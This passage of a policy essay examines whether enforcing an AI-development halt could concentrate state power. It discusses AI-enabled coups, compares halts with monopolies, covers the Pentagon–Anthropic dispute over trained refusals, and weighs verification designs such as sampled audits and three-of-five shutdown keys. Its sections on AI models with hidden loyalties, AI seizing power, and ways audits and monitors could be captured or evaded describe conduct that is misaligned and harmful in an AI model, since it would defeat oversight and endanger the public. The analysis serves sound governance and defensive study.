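| Publication | Legal deadlines, lawsuits and a free press | The Party decides |
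| Replacing those in charge | The president can dismiss officials, and voters can replace the president | The Party leadership decides |

Chinese citizens sue officials and sometimes win, usually over matters such as land or permits. But the Party's political and legal affairs committees oversee judges, prosecutors and police together, and in 2017 the country's chief justice publicly denounced judicial independence as a false Western ideal. A court would be very unlikely to stop a search that the leadership considered necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

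China has few formal checks on power to lose, so enforcement would mainly shift power within the Chinese system. Local governments compete to attract AI companies, and large technology firms know things about their own systems that officials do not. A national register of chips and regular interviews with researchers would make both groups less independent and strengthen the central leadership, particularly the Ministry of State Security. That shift would most benefit a leader with no fixed date for leaving office, and Xi Jinping ended the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018.

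The new information would also help the state control people it can already detain. A scientist might no longer be able to move quietly to another company or leave the country. But a halt would deny the Party better AI for censorship and surveillance, and foreign inspectors would see facilities that no Chinese journalist can enter.

Enforcement would probably change the law more in the United States, where Congress would have to give agencies new powers, than in China, where the law might hardly change. But people in China would have less chance of reversing an abuse. After a search, an American company could lose its chips for a year and still win in court, or help elect a Congress that cut the agency's budget. A Chinese company would have to persuade the officials who ordered the search, or their superiors in the Party.

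## Whether the enforcing state could suffer an AI-enabled coup

Court rulings and votes in a legislature stop a leader only if officials, police and soldiers act on them. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got inside, and 190 of them voted to cancel the decree. The general in charge of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out. Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement. A leader with enough AI might no longer need the cooperation of people like that general.

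### Why seizing power takes so many people

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's 2011 dataset lists 457 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2010. In 227 of them, the plotters held power for at least a week. Plotters rarely control the whole army. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), explains that they can still win because officers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, often by taking over a radio station. They need the rest of the army only to stay in its barracks.

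Self-coups succeed more often than other coups because the leader already commands the army and police. John Chin, who studies coups at Carnegie Mellon University, counted about 150 self-coup attempts since 1946, of which more than four in five succeeded. But a president still needs the support of the security forces. Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in 1992 with the army's backing and stayed in power for eight more years. Pedro Castillo tried to close it in 2022 without that backing, and police arrested him within hours.

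Civilians can matter as much as soldiers in deciding whether a coup succeeds. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp's supporters took Berlin without a fight, but civil servants would not carry out their orders, workers went on strike across Germany, and Kapp gave up after four days.

These figures cover only attempted coups. They leave out every leader who never tried because the army would have refused. If AI made the army's cooperation unnecessary, there could be more attempts, including in old democracies that haven't had one for generations, and past success rates can't show how many more.

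### How AI could take their place

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if AI surpassed the best human experts at skills such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and could control robots that replace soldiers. It identifies three risk factors.

One route to a coup is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. A president would not have to demand this loyalty openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. In some situations, the robots would then obey an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

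AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve one side while serving another. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company or project is most likely to arrange this. Once AI systems did most of the research, that person could have them build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. An army could eventually buy a system that had inherited it. In 2025, secretly doing this to a prominent model would have been very difficult, because the deception that developers could train into AI was still basic and easy to discover.

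The third factor is exclusive access. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and an executive or president could demand a version without safeguards, citing productivity or national security. If only a few people had an AI far better than everyone else's at strategy and hacking, their opponents might not know how far behind they were.

Forethought gives no probability for an AI-enabled coup. Its argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, but not on anyone having solved the problem of controlling superintelligence. An AI with hidden goals might help a leader take power and then seize it for itself.

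### What enforcement would add

Policing AI would create thousands of jobs in which a person could refuse an improper order or tell a journalist about it. Existing models could do part of this work, such as comparing a data centre's power use with its declarations. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch some 16 million people. An agency that used language models might need only a small fraction as many employees, which would leave fewer people who might leak to journalists, as Edward Snowden did.

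Force is much harder to automate than surveillance. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the police and soldiers in the city held back, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. A government with the AI of 2026 could use very few staff to find its opponents, but it would still need many people willing to arrest them.

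A halt might not preserve that protection forever. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to allow safe, single-purpose AI, such as self-driving cars. Software that steers a drone or recognises a target may need far less training than a general model, so armed forces could keep automating weapons while obeying the limits. These weapons would lack the planning ability that Forethought fears most, but to stage a coup, a leader might need only enough of them to control the capital city. Countries that wanted a halt to reduce the risk of coups would also have to limit autonomous weapons.

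A loyal AI workforce could grow most easily in military and intelligence data centres, because treaty inspections there could be lighter and would cover only forbidden AI development. Legislators would need their own right to inspect these sites and to ask what the AI was doing as well as how it was trained.

Enforcement would also weaken people who might resist a coup, though they would keep some access to AI. Companies could keep running their existing models, but in declared facilities with government inspectors on site, and a leader could order those facilities disconnected. Private groups could still run one of the largest open-weight models on the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored, but a government site with 100,000 H100s could run more than 6,000 times as many copies. Forethought warns that sharing a model does little to spread power if one side has most of the computing capacity.

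Automated inspection could also create a hidden loyalty. If software replaced the people who check data centres, whoever controlled it could secretly exempt one site. Doing so would be harder under a treaty than under one state acting alone, because a foreign partner would have a strong reason to insist on using its own instruments.

### A halt compared with a monopoly

The three risk factors depend heavily on whether the enforcing state obeys its own limits. The table compares four arrangements, assuming each lasts about a decade.

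| Arrangement | AI workforce loyal to a leader | Hidden loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race among companies | Could eventually replace soldiers | Possible, but rival companies could check one another's systems | Brief, unless automated research lets one company pull away |
| Halt that binds the state | Mostly surveillance and office work, plus any autonomous weapons the treaty allows | Limited to what people can hide in models at about the present level | The same kind of AI as others have, but on many more chips |
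| Halt that the leader secretly breaks | As above, until the secret project succeeds | Outside auditors do not know the new model exists | Complete if the project succeeds |
| Monopoly | Could eventually replace soldiers | Outsiders may lack the skill to find them | Complete and legal |

If a halt holds, the most dangerous systems in Forethought's scenarios would never be built. Nobody could pass a loyalty down through increasingly capable generations of AI, and auditors would have years to study a fairly stable set of models. But the leader would still have the files and informants gained through enforcement. A halt could therefore make an AI-enabled self-coup much harder and a conventional one somewhat easier.

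A monopoly regime has the disadvantages of enforcement without that benefit. Forethought thinks a single national project would be especially dangerous because nobody outside would understand its systems well enough to audit them, no competitors would push it to share them, and one hidden flaw could affect the whole army. Forethought also lists restricting competitors and sabotaging rival projects among the ways a leading project could extend its lead, and both would be government policy in a monopoly regime.

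Someone other than the president could also seize power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the scientist in charge of an American national project secretly makes its AI systems loyal to himself, and military robots built with those systems later surround the White House. A halt to AI development would eliminate that scientist's job, but a national monopoly would make it one of the most powerful in the world.

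Forethought does not reject a central project in every case. One project might be safer from foreign spies and under less pressure to cut corners than several competing ones. If a government built one anyway, Forethought would want private companies to keep a share of the work, and courts, legislators and preferably allied countries to oversee the project. Those conditions would make a monopoly less dangerous, but a leader could gain more by breaking them than by breaking an inspectorate's rules.

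### What the models of 2026 can already do

A halt that began now would leave governments with stronger AI than Forethought had in mind when it called coup-enabling systems a future problem. The clearest change is in hacking, where Anthropic's Mythos reportedly defeated the National Security Agency's defences. To stop a coup, loyal officers need to know what is happening elsewhere, and someone who could interfere with military communications could keep them from finding out.

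Forethought did not think anyone could gain an army through hacking alone, because few weapons ran without human operators. That still seems right. A faction with Mythos could cause confusion at a critical moment, but it would need people to take advantage of the confusion.

A halt would also preserve whatever lead existed when it began. Without a halt, open-weight models might match the hacking skills of today's strongest closed models in six or seven months. If the limits prevented anyone from training a new model with those skills, those who held the strongest closed models could keep their advantage for as long as the halt lasted. Defenders could reduce that advantage by using the same models to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic began this work by giving organisations that maintain widely used software early access to Mythos. A treaty could require such access before the limits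 took effect.

### A leader who secretly breaks the halt

Scher and colleagues say covert projects by member governments could cause their agreement to fail. A determined government might be able to hide a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 10^26 FLOP in about four months, a hundred times the main limit. But some companies had already used more than 10^26 FLOP on a single model by 2025, so the leader would gain little without better algorithms or a larger site.

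Better algorithms require researchers, so the government would again need people to cooperate. The six leading companies that publish lists of contributors to their models credit an average of about 450 people each. A secret project might manage with fewer, but each recruit would know that the government was breaking a treaty meant to prevent human extinction, and any member country would have to offer asylum to a recruit who revealed it. AI that could do the research would replace most of these people, so a halt would offer better protection if it began before today's unreliable AI research systems improved much further.

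The leader could also break the halt openly, perhaps by claiming that another country had cheated first. By then the government would have a register of every large cluster and inspectors inside most of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the world's AI chips in working order allows a short breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to build a forbidden system after deciding to break the rules. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI. Keeping the chips would also make it easier for a leader to turn a halt into a monopoly, though foreign governments would probably notice quickly if the leader seized data centres, and might attack them.

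### Safeguards inside the state's AI

Forethought would start by training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power or plant a hidden loyalty. It more tentatively suggests barring fully autonomous weapons from ever firing on the country's own citizens. No one person should command enough of them to stage a coup. Orders could go through many human officers who each control a few machines, or large operations could require approval from several senior people.

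The hard cases would come in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court give opposite orders and each claims the law's support. Forethought considers three ways for an AI to decide, and finds a danger in each:

- It could follow what the authors of its rules intended, but those authors might have had intentions that nobody else knew about.
- It could predict how a committee such as a court would rule, but the committee could then seize power itself.
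- It could interpret the rules on its own, but it might accept a loophole that no one had foreseen.

Human soldiers face the same question and often get it wrong, but not all in the same way, so a leader can never be sure how many will obey. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all reach the same decision, and a leader could test a copy privately beforehand. This is a strong reason to buy military AI from several independent developers, which Forethought recommends mainly to protect against hidden loyalties.

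Forethought wants outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, training data and training code. Developers should also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that anyone could detect later tampering. These checks would have to apply to presidents and chief executives as well as junior staff, because the people at the top have the most opportunity to order a change.

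Forethought would also give legislators of all major parties, auditors and others the same general-purpose AI that the president has. If a president's AI drafted an emergency decree overnight, the opposition's AI could check it for legal flaws by morning. Forethought would limit access to weapons design and have several public bodies supervise it.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that some can't be changed without other people's consent, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only if they see an easy chance. Safeguards could deter an opportunist even if a determined leader with years to prepare could dismantle them one at a time. Forethought also argues that a government cannot rewrite the terms of service of the AI it buys, an idea the Pentagon tested in 2026.

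### Whether a supplier can refuse: the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

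On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it did not, he said, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk or perhaps compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law the government can use to direct private industry. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

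Anthropic challenged the exclusion under two laws, in two courts, and got opposite results. In August the California judge found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the law at issue, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a broader law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

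The ruling does not ban Anthropic from the whole federal government, and it may not be final. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

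The Pentagon has a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that armed forces cannot base plans on a crucial supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters elect the president but not Anthropic's executives, so a company able to veto military operations would also be a concentration of power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another supplier.

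So a supplier can refuse the government, at least if it is rich. The government did not carry out its threat to compel Anthropic, and the appeals court noted that the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Refusing might be harder for an AI company that could no longer train better models because of a halt and had government inspectors in its data centres.

The refusal did much less to restrain the state. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The Pentagon did not need to change those terms, because it could go to other companies. Having several suppliers protects an army if one developer is treacherous, but it also lets the army easily replace a developer that has scruples. Only a rule that applied to every supplier, such as an act of Congress, would have prevented the Pentagon from avoiding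 the limits by switching companies.

The ruling also creates a problem for Forethought's main safeguard. If a trained refusal is enough to exclude a product, developers who want military contracts have a reason to leave refusals out. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now exclude any contractor for enforcing restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

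The dispute is an imperfect test, because it concerned uses that the Pentagon considered lawful. A model that refused only clearly illegal orders might satisfy a demand for "all lawful uses". But leaders who attempt self-coups usually claim to be acting legally. Yoon's decree, for example, cited the martial-law power in South Korea's constitution.

### Coup prevention as a way to install allies

Political scientists call the steps rulers take to prevent coups "coup-proofing". In a 1999 study of Saudi Arabia, Syria and Iraq, James Quinlivan described how rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own communities, and built separate armed forces to watch the regular army. Saddam Hussein used such methods and ruled Iraq for 24 years, until a foreign invasion removed him.

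Forethought wants to protect the constitution from everyone, including the leader. A president could use the same language to protect their own power. They could cite the risk of hidden loyalties in AI models as a reason to vet engineers, replace auditors and exclude companies they distrusted. A loyal auditor could then certify that a model had no hidden loyalties when it in fact served the president. Outsiders would find the auditor's claim hard to disprove, since the evidence would be classified and few of them would have the skill to examine it.

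Congress wrote a law to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, but the Pentagon used it against Anthropic, a supplier whose restrictions would have limited the government. The appeals judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but still let the Pentagon use the law to remove the company. Even if the Pentagon was right about this supplier, a president planning a self-coup could use the same power.

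Much therefore depends on who can appoint and dismiss the auditors. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, auditors would be safer from dismissal under Congress than in an executive agency. Congress could also let the minority party choose some of them and give each auditor the right to examine any model the government uses.

The timing of controls on military AI also matters. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) found that rival security forces make coups more likely to fail, but that creating a new one can provoke the army into attempting a coup. Officials who expect to lose influence may likewise resist new AI controls, and they can more easily call them a partisan purge if a president introduces them during a crisis. Legislators of both parties would be more likely to agree on the auditors before either party knew who would be president when the powers first mattered.

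## Whether technical limits could bind the enforcing state

Laws restrain an inspectorate only while officials obey them. Some researchers want to depend less on obedience by designing monitoring equipment that reveals little beyond whether a data centre is following a rule, and a shutdown system that no single person can operate. A president who took control of an inspectorate with these safeguards would gain much less than from one without them.

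In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe in detail six kinds of evidence that such monitoring might use: security features built into AI chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, far more than the 16 H100-equivalents at which monitoring starts in the MIRI draft agreement. They warn that monitoring without adequate restraint could centralise information and power.

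### What each method reveals

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades many of these tools for readiness. A high grade means no technical obstacle remains, and a low grade means the tool has no working prototype. The table combines these grades with assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What the monitor learns | What the monitor can control | Possible misuse | Maturity |
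|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | How hard the chips are working, and roughly at what | Nothing | Inferring a company's plans from its activity | Meters exist, but nobody can turn their readings into an exact amount of computation |
| Network taps | The data passing along a cable, or only fingerprints of it | Nothing, if the tap only listens | Reading customers' data; hidden functions for sabotage | Designs exist, but matching traffic between chips to declared work is an unsolved problem |
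| Cameras and resident inspectors | Who enters, and whether anyone moves or alters the chips | Nothing directly | Watching staff; stealing secrets | Ready |
| Remote location checks | The region a chip is in | Nothing | Tracing the hardware of a critic or a laboratory | Low |
| On-chip reporting | Which code, data and models a chip used | Nothing, unless the chip also refuses unapproved work | Detailed surveillance of private computing | Limited versions exist, but are probably not secure against a state |
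| Rerunning declared work | Whether a sample of the work matches the declaration | Nothing | Copying code, models and customers' data | Limited experiments; nobody has built the secure facilities that treaty inspectors would need |
| Remote shutdown | Little | Whether the chips run at all | Disabling a rival, a newspaper or an opposition party | Ready for whole data centres; low for secure locks inside chips |

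Most of the enforcement methods that a government could use soonest give people the least protection from that government. It could post inspectors and install kill-switches with existing technology, but the chip features that might replace inspectors are still immature. A halt that began next year would therefore probably rely at first on on-site inspectors and a kill-switch that someone controls.

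One exception is slow cabling, which lets owners run old models but not train large new ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

Location checks could also reveal fairly little. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show how far away it could be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That may be enough to show the chip has not left the country, without revealing which building it is in.

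Power readings give much rougher estimates. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip may do anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the work it could theoretically do. Suppose that inspectors could nevertheless account for a site's work to within 5 per cent. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 5 per cent of a month's work is 360,000 chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips run at 40 per cent of their capacity. In two months, the unexplained work could reach the main limit in the MIRI draft. Reaching the limit of 10^27 FLOP that some other proposals use would take more than 150 years. A government that sets low limits, or keeps lowering them as algorithms improve, will therefore need methods that reveal more about a site's work.

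### How a check can return one answer

Suppose a company declares that it trained a medium-sized model with approved methods, and inspectors want to confirm this without copying the model or reading its training data. They can use hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from files of any size. Changing a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. If the company first adds a secret random number to each file, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the contents either.

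The check could combine components that Baker and colleagues describe in the following way:

1. During training, the company regularly saves its code, its data and the unfinished model. It gives the inspectors a hash of each file but keeps the files, so it cannot later change the record without the inspectors noticing.
2. Both sides read and approve a test program.
3. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers and add them together, and the sum determines which stretches of the training run to check. Neither side can steer the choice.
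4. The company brings the files for those stretches to a facility that neither side controls alone. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they can trust the result. The company guards the room around them and everything that leaves it, so it knows that its secrets stay inside.
5. The computers confirm that the files match the original hashes. They then repeat each chosen stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy of the model.
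6. The program compares the chip-hours that all the company's declared work needed with the total that its chips were running, to see whether there was time for a large undeclared job.
7. The facility releases one answer, "compliant" or "not compliant", and both sides watch the computers being wiped.

The same procedure could test a government. The agency that runs a military data centre would take the company's place, and a foreign partner or an auditor working for the legislature would act as the inspector.

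Checking a sample works well against large violations but poorly against small ones. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false stretch is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 60 checks, they have a 95 per cent chance if one stretch in 20 is false, 45 per cent if it is one in 100, and only 6 per cent if it is one in 1,000. But four separate audits with a 45 per cent chance each would together have about a 91 per cent chance of catching a violation that continued throughout.

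Honest companies can also fail these checks. Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them may slightly change the result, so a rerun does not always match exactly. If each check of honest work had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, a company that faced 300 checks would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something ambiguous could ask for clarification, then investigate further, demand more intrusive checks or order a temporary pause. Without a second test to rule out false alarms, a system built to protect privacy could give officials frequent reasons to override it.

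### Newer designs

Recent research has reduced the overhead of parts of this procedure. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets cloud customers check that a provider trained and ran their model as promised. The paper reports that AFTUNE slows training only a little, because the chips hash many pieces of a large file at once. Customers check a random sample of the work, and the provider does not learn which parts until the audit. However, AFTUNE was designed to catch cheating by a cloud company, not by a government with its own intelligence services.

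*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies a similar idea to a trained model's answers. The company commits to a record of the values the model calculated while producing an answer, and the verifier checks parts of that record. The method assumes that both sides know how the model's parts connect, which many AI companies keep secret.

Other researchers would check only what enters and leaves a data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps that hash all the data on every cable to the outside world. An auditor could later demand the data behind a particular hash, and that data would go to a private facility for checking. Simple optical splitters copy the signals, so the two sides need not agree on a processor they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect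 a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

An auditor who may demand any record could pick out a journalist's. Choosing records at random, as in the procedure above, would prevent this, but investigators with a specific tip would want an exception. A warrant requirement would suit that exception well, because a judge could limit the search to the records the tip concerned.

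### A yes-or-no answer can still be a search

A facility that releases only "compliant" or "not compliant" after each test can still be used to spy on people. One test could look for a training run above the legal limit, and another could look for any customer who had asked an AI model about a planned protest. With 20 such yes-or-no answers, an official could in principle single out one person among a million.

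Privacy therefore depends on who approves the questions as well as how short the answers are. If companies can read a test beforehand, they can refuse an improper one, but a dishonest company could use what it learns to prepare. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. The secret tests would be the easiest to abuse at home, so an independent court or auditor should have to read them before inspectors use them.

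Checks on how finished models are used raise another problem, because they require someone to keep records of what users asked. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model, so expense would not stop a government from demanding that companies keep them for years. They suggest deleting records within days, storing only a random sample, or letting large customers keep their own. A law would have to require such limits, since neither the chips nor the hashes would force anyone to delete records.

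### A shutdown that needs three of five keys

A chip could be designed to slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a digital licence. Whoever issues the licences can then shut down chips anywhere in the country without sending anyone to the building. Baker and colleagues mention a milder version in which the owner's chips issue the licences, and inspectors would learn that the chips were running but could not stop them.

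If a government insists on a switch, it can divide control of the switch among several people. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret so that any three of five people can recover it but any two learn nothing about it. The secret is the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one other point on the curve. It takes three points to determine the parabola, because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Later methods let three people sign an order together without assembling the whole signing key in one place.

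Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, but do not specify which ones. For example, the executive, the legislature, a court, the data centre's operator and a foreign partner could each hold one key, and a shutdown order could require signatures from three of the five.

| Who signs | Who refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executive, legislature, operator | Court, foreign partner | The chips stop |
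| Executive, operator, foreign partner | Legislature, court | The chips stop without the consent of either domestic check |
| Legislature, court, foreign partner | Executive, operator | The chips stop, even if they belong to the government |
| Executive, operator | Legislature, court, foreign partner | The chips keep running |
| Legislature, court | Executive, operator, foreign partner | The chips keep running |

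Any three keyholders can order a shutdown, and any three can block one by refusing to sign. The president belongs to six of the ten possible groups of three. The rule lets the other keyholders stop a secret government project against the president's wishes, which an ordinary inspectorate could not do. But the legislature and the court cannot protect a private company from a shutdown the president wants if the operator and the foreign partner also sign.

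Lawmakers could correct this by requiring the court's signature and any two others. The court alone could then block a shutdown, even one urgently needed to stop a dangerous system. Lawmakers might let the president cut a site's external network connection for a day while the judges considered the evidence.

The system's default also matters, because a missing keyholder makes a shutdown harder if chips run until three keyholders order them to stop, but easier if chips stop unless three keyholders renew their licences. A president who wanted to disable the opposition's computers would prefer the second system. If the court's key were lost and the foreign partner had left the treaty, the president, the legislature and the operator would all have to sign each renewal, so any one of them could shut down every licensed chip in the country by not signing.

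### When one person controls several keys

Five keys restrain a president only if the other holders are free to refuse. The operator of a military data centre takes orders from the president, who would in effect have two keys there. The president would then need only one more signature for a shutdown, and stopping the president's own systems would require all three other holders to agree. If the legislature's key belonged to a leader of the president's party who would never refuse, the president would in effect have three keys at military sites, and nobody could shut down the chips there against the president's wishes. At a private data centre, the president would have two keys and need only one more signature, from the operator, the court or the foreign partner.

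Suppose each of the other four keyholders had a 20 per cent chance of giving in to an improper order, independently of the rest. The president would get the two extra signatures about 18 per cent of the time. If one of the four, the operator, always obeyed, the figure would rise to 49 per cent. Real keyholders would face the same emergency and political pressure, so their decisions would not be independent. A law that named five institutions could in practice produce only two or three independent decisions.

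The equipment needs as much protection as the keyholders. An agency that made both the devices that hold the keys and the software that counts the signatures might be able to act without any keyholder's consent. Dividing that work among suppliers, and letting each keyholder's own experts inspect the result, would make the rule requiring their consent more credible.

Even a perfect system of keys would not stop a president from sending soldiers to cut a data centre's power. But the soldiers might refuse, and the public would probably hear about it. Remote shutdown removes the need for soldiers, which is a good reason for a state worried about coups not to build it. The state could instead rely on switches inside each data centre, which would be slower but would need someone on site to operate them.

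### Insecure chips and the return of the inspectors

All the methods that rely on features inside chips could fail if someone breaks those features. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by leading companies. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and software on chips. Manufacturers can repair some flaws with new software, but a flaw in the hardware itself usually remains for the life of the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

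A weak lock on AI chips would restrict citizens more than the state. A university laboratory probably could not defeat one, but a major government, with its own chip experts and intelligence services, might. If a country's leaders could unlock their own chips while everyone else's stayed locked, locks meant to halt AI development could help give those leaders a monopoly on it. Chips in government data centres would therefore need stronger independent checks than chips in private ones.

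Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because designers can keep them simple and both sides can take apart random samples. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, also favours hardware with a single narrow purpose, together with a data centre that both sides have verified. But precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

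Until such equipment is trustworthy, governments will probably rely on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but they say physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Cameras and inspectors can show that nobody has moved the chips, and an inspector with access to the code can find out what the chips are doing. Inspections would make a halt possible sooner, but they would also give officials the general view of private computing that better equipment is meant to prevent.

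More research could shorten that period, and it has cost little so far. One leading approach is a secure processor attached to AI chips. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for it in 2024, about the price of 137 H100 chips.

### Updates that widen a narrow tool

A device that counts only chip-hours today could read customers' files after a software update. Chips with secure boot run only approved system software, and the manufacturer usually approves it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspectorate might take over approval if it did not trust the manufacturer. The inspectorate could then decide what every monitored chip reported, even if its original powers were narrow.

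Engineers could prevent this by making devices that cannot be updated, but then nobody could fix their security flaws. A compromise would be to require several keyholders to approve each update, and to publish a hash of the approved software so that owners could check whether their devices were running anything else. Publishing the hash would be most useful if owners could legally refuse any version whose hash had not been published.

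A state can expand the rules it enforces without changing the equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that a single system for running tests is worth building because it could check many different rules. Their examples include limits on dangerous capabilities and a requirement that widely used models uphold norms such as truthfulness. A government with its own idea of truth could use the same secure facility to enforce censorship, and the hashes and random samples would work just as well. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the permitted tests in the law, so that officials would need a new vote to add one.

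### Researchers and weapons

Safeguards on chips don't protect the people whose research a halt restricts. Three of the six kinds of evidence that Baker and colleagues describe come from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. These sources could be used sooner than most technical methods, and Barnett and colleagues consider tracking key researchers ready to use now. Interviews can't be left to a sealed facility that reports only whether a scientist complied and erases everything else.

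Governments can still limit what interviewers ask. Baker and colleagues propose restricting interviews to an agreed list of questions, mainly to protect company secrets, and a similar list could keep officials from asking about a researcher's politics or friends. They also decline to recommend work on better lie detectors because governments could abuse them, even though they would make interviews more reliable. But a list of questions restrains only the interviewer, and an intelligence agency could still read the same researcher's messages.

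Weapons are another gap in these limits. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. Armed forces are unlikely to let foreigners examine the software in their drones. A president could therefore follow every rule about data centres and pass every check while still commanding the machines most useful in a coup.
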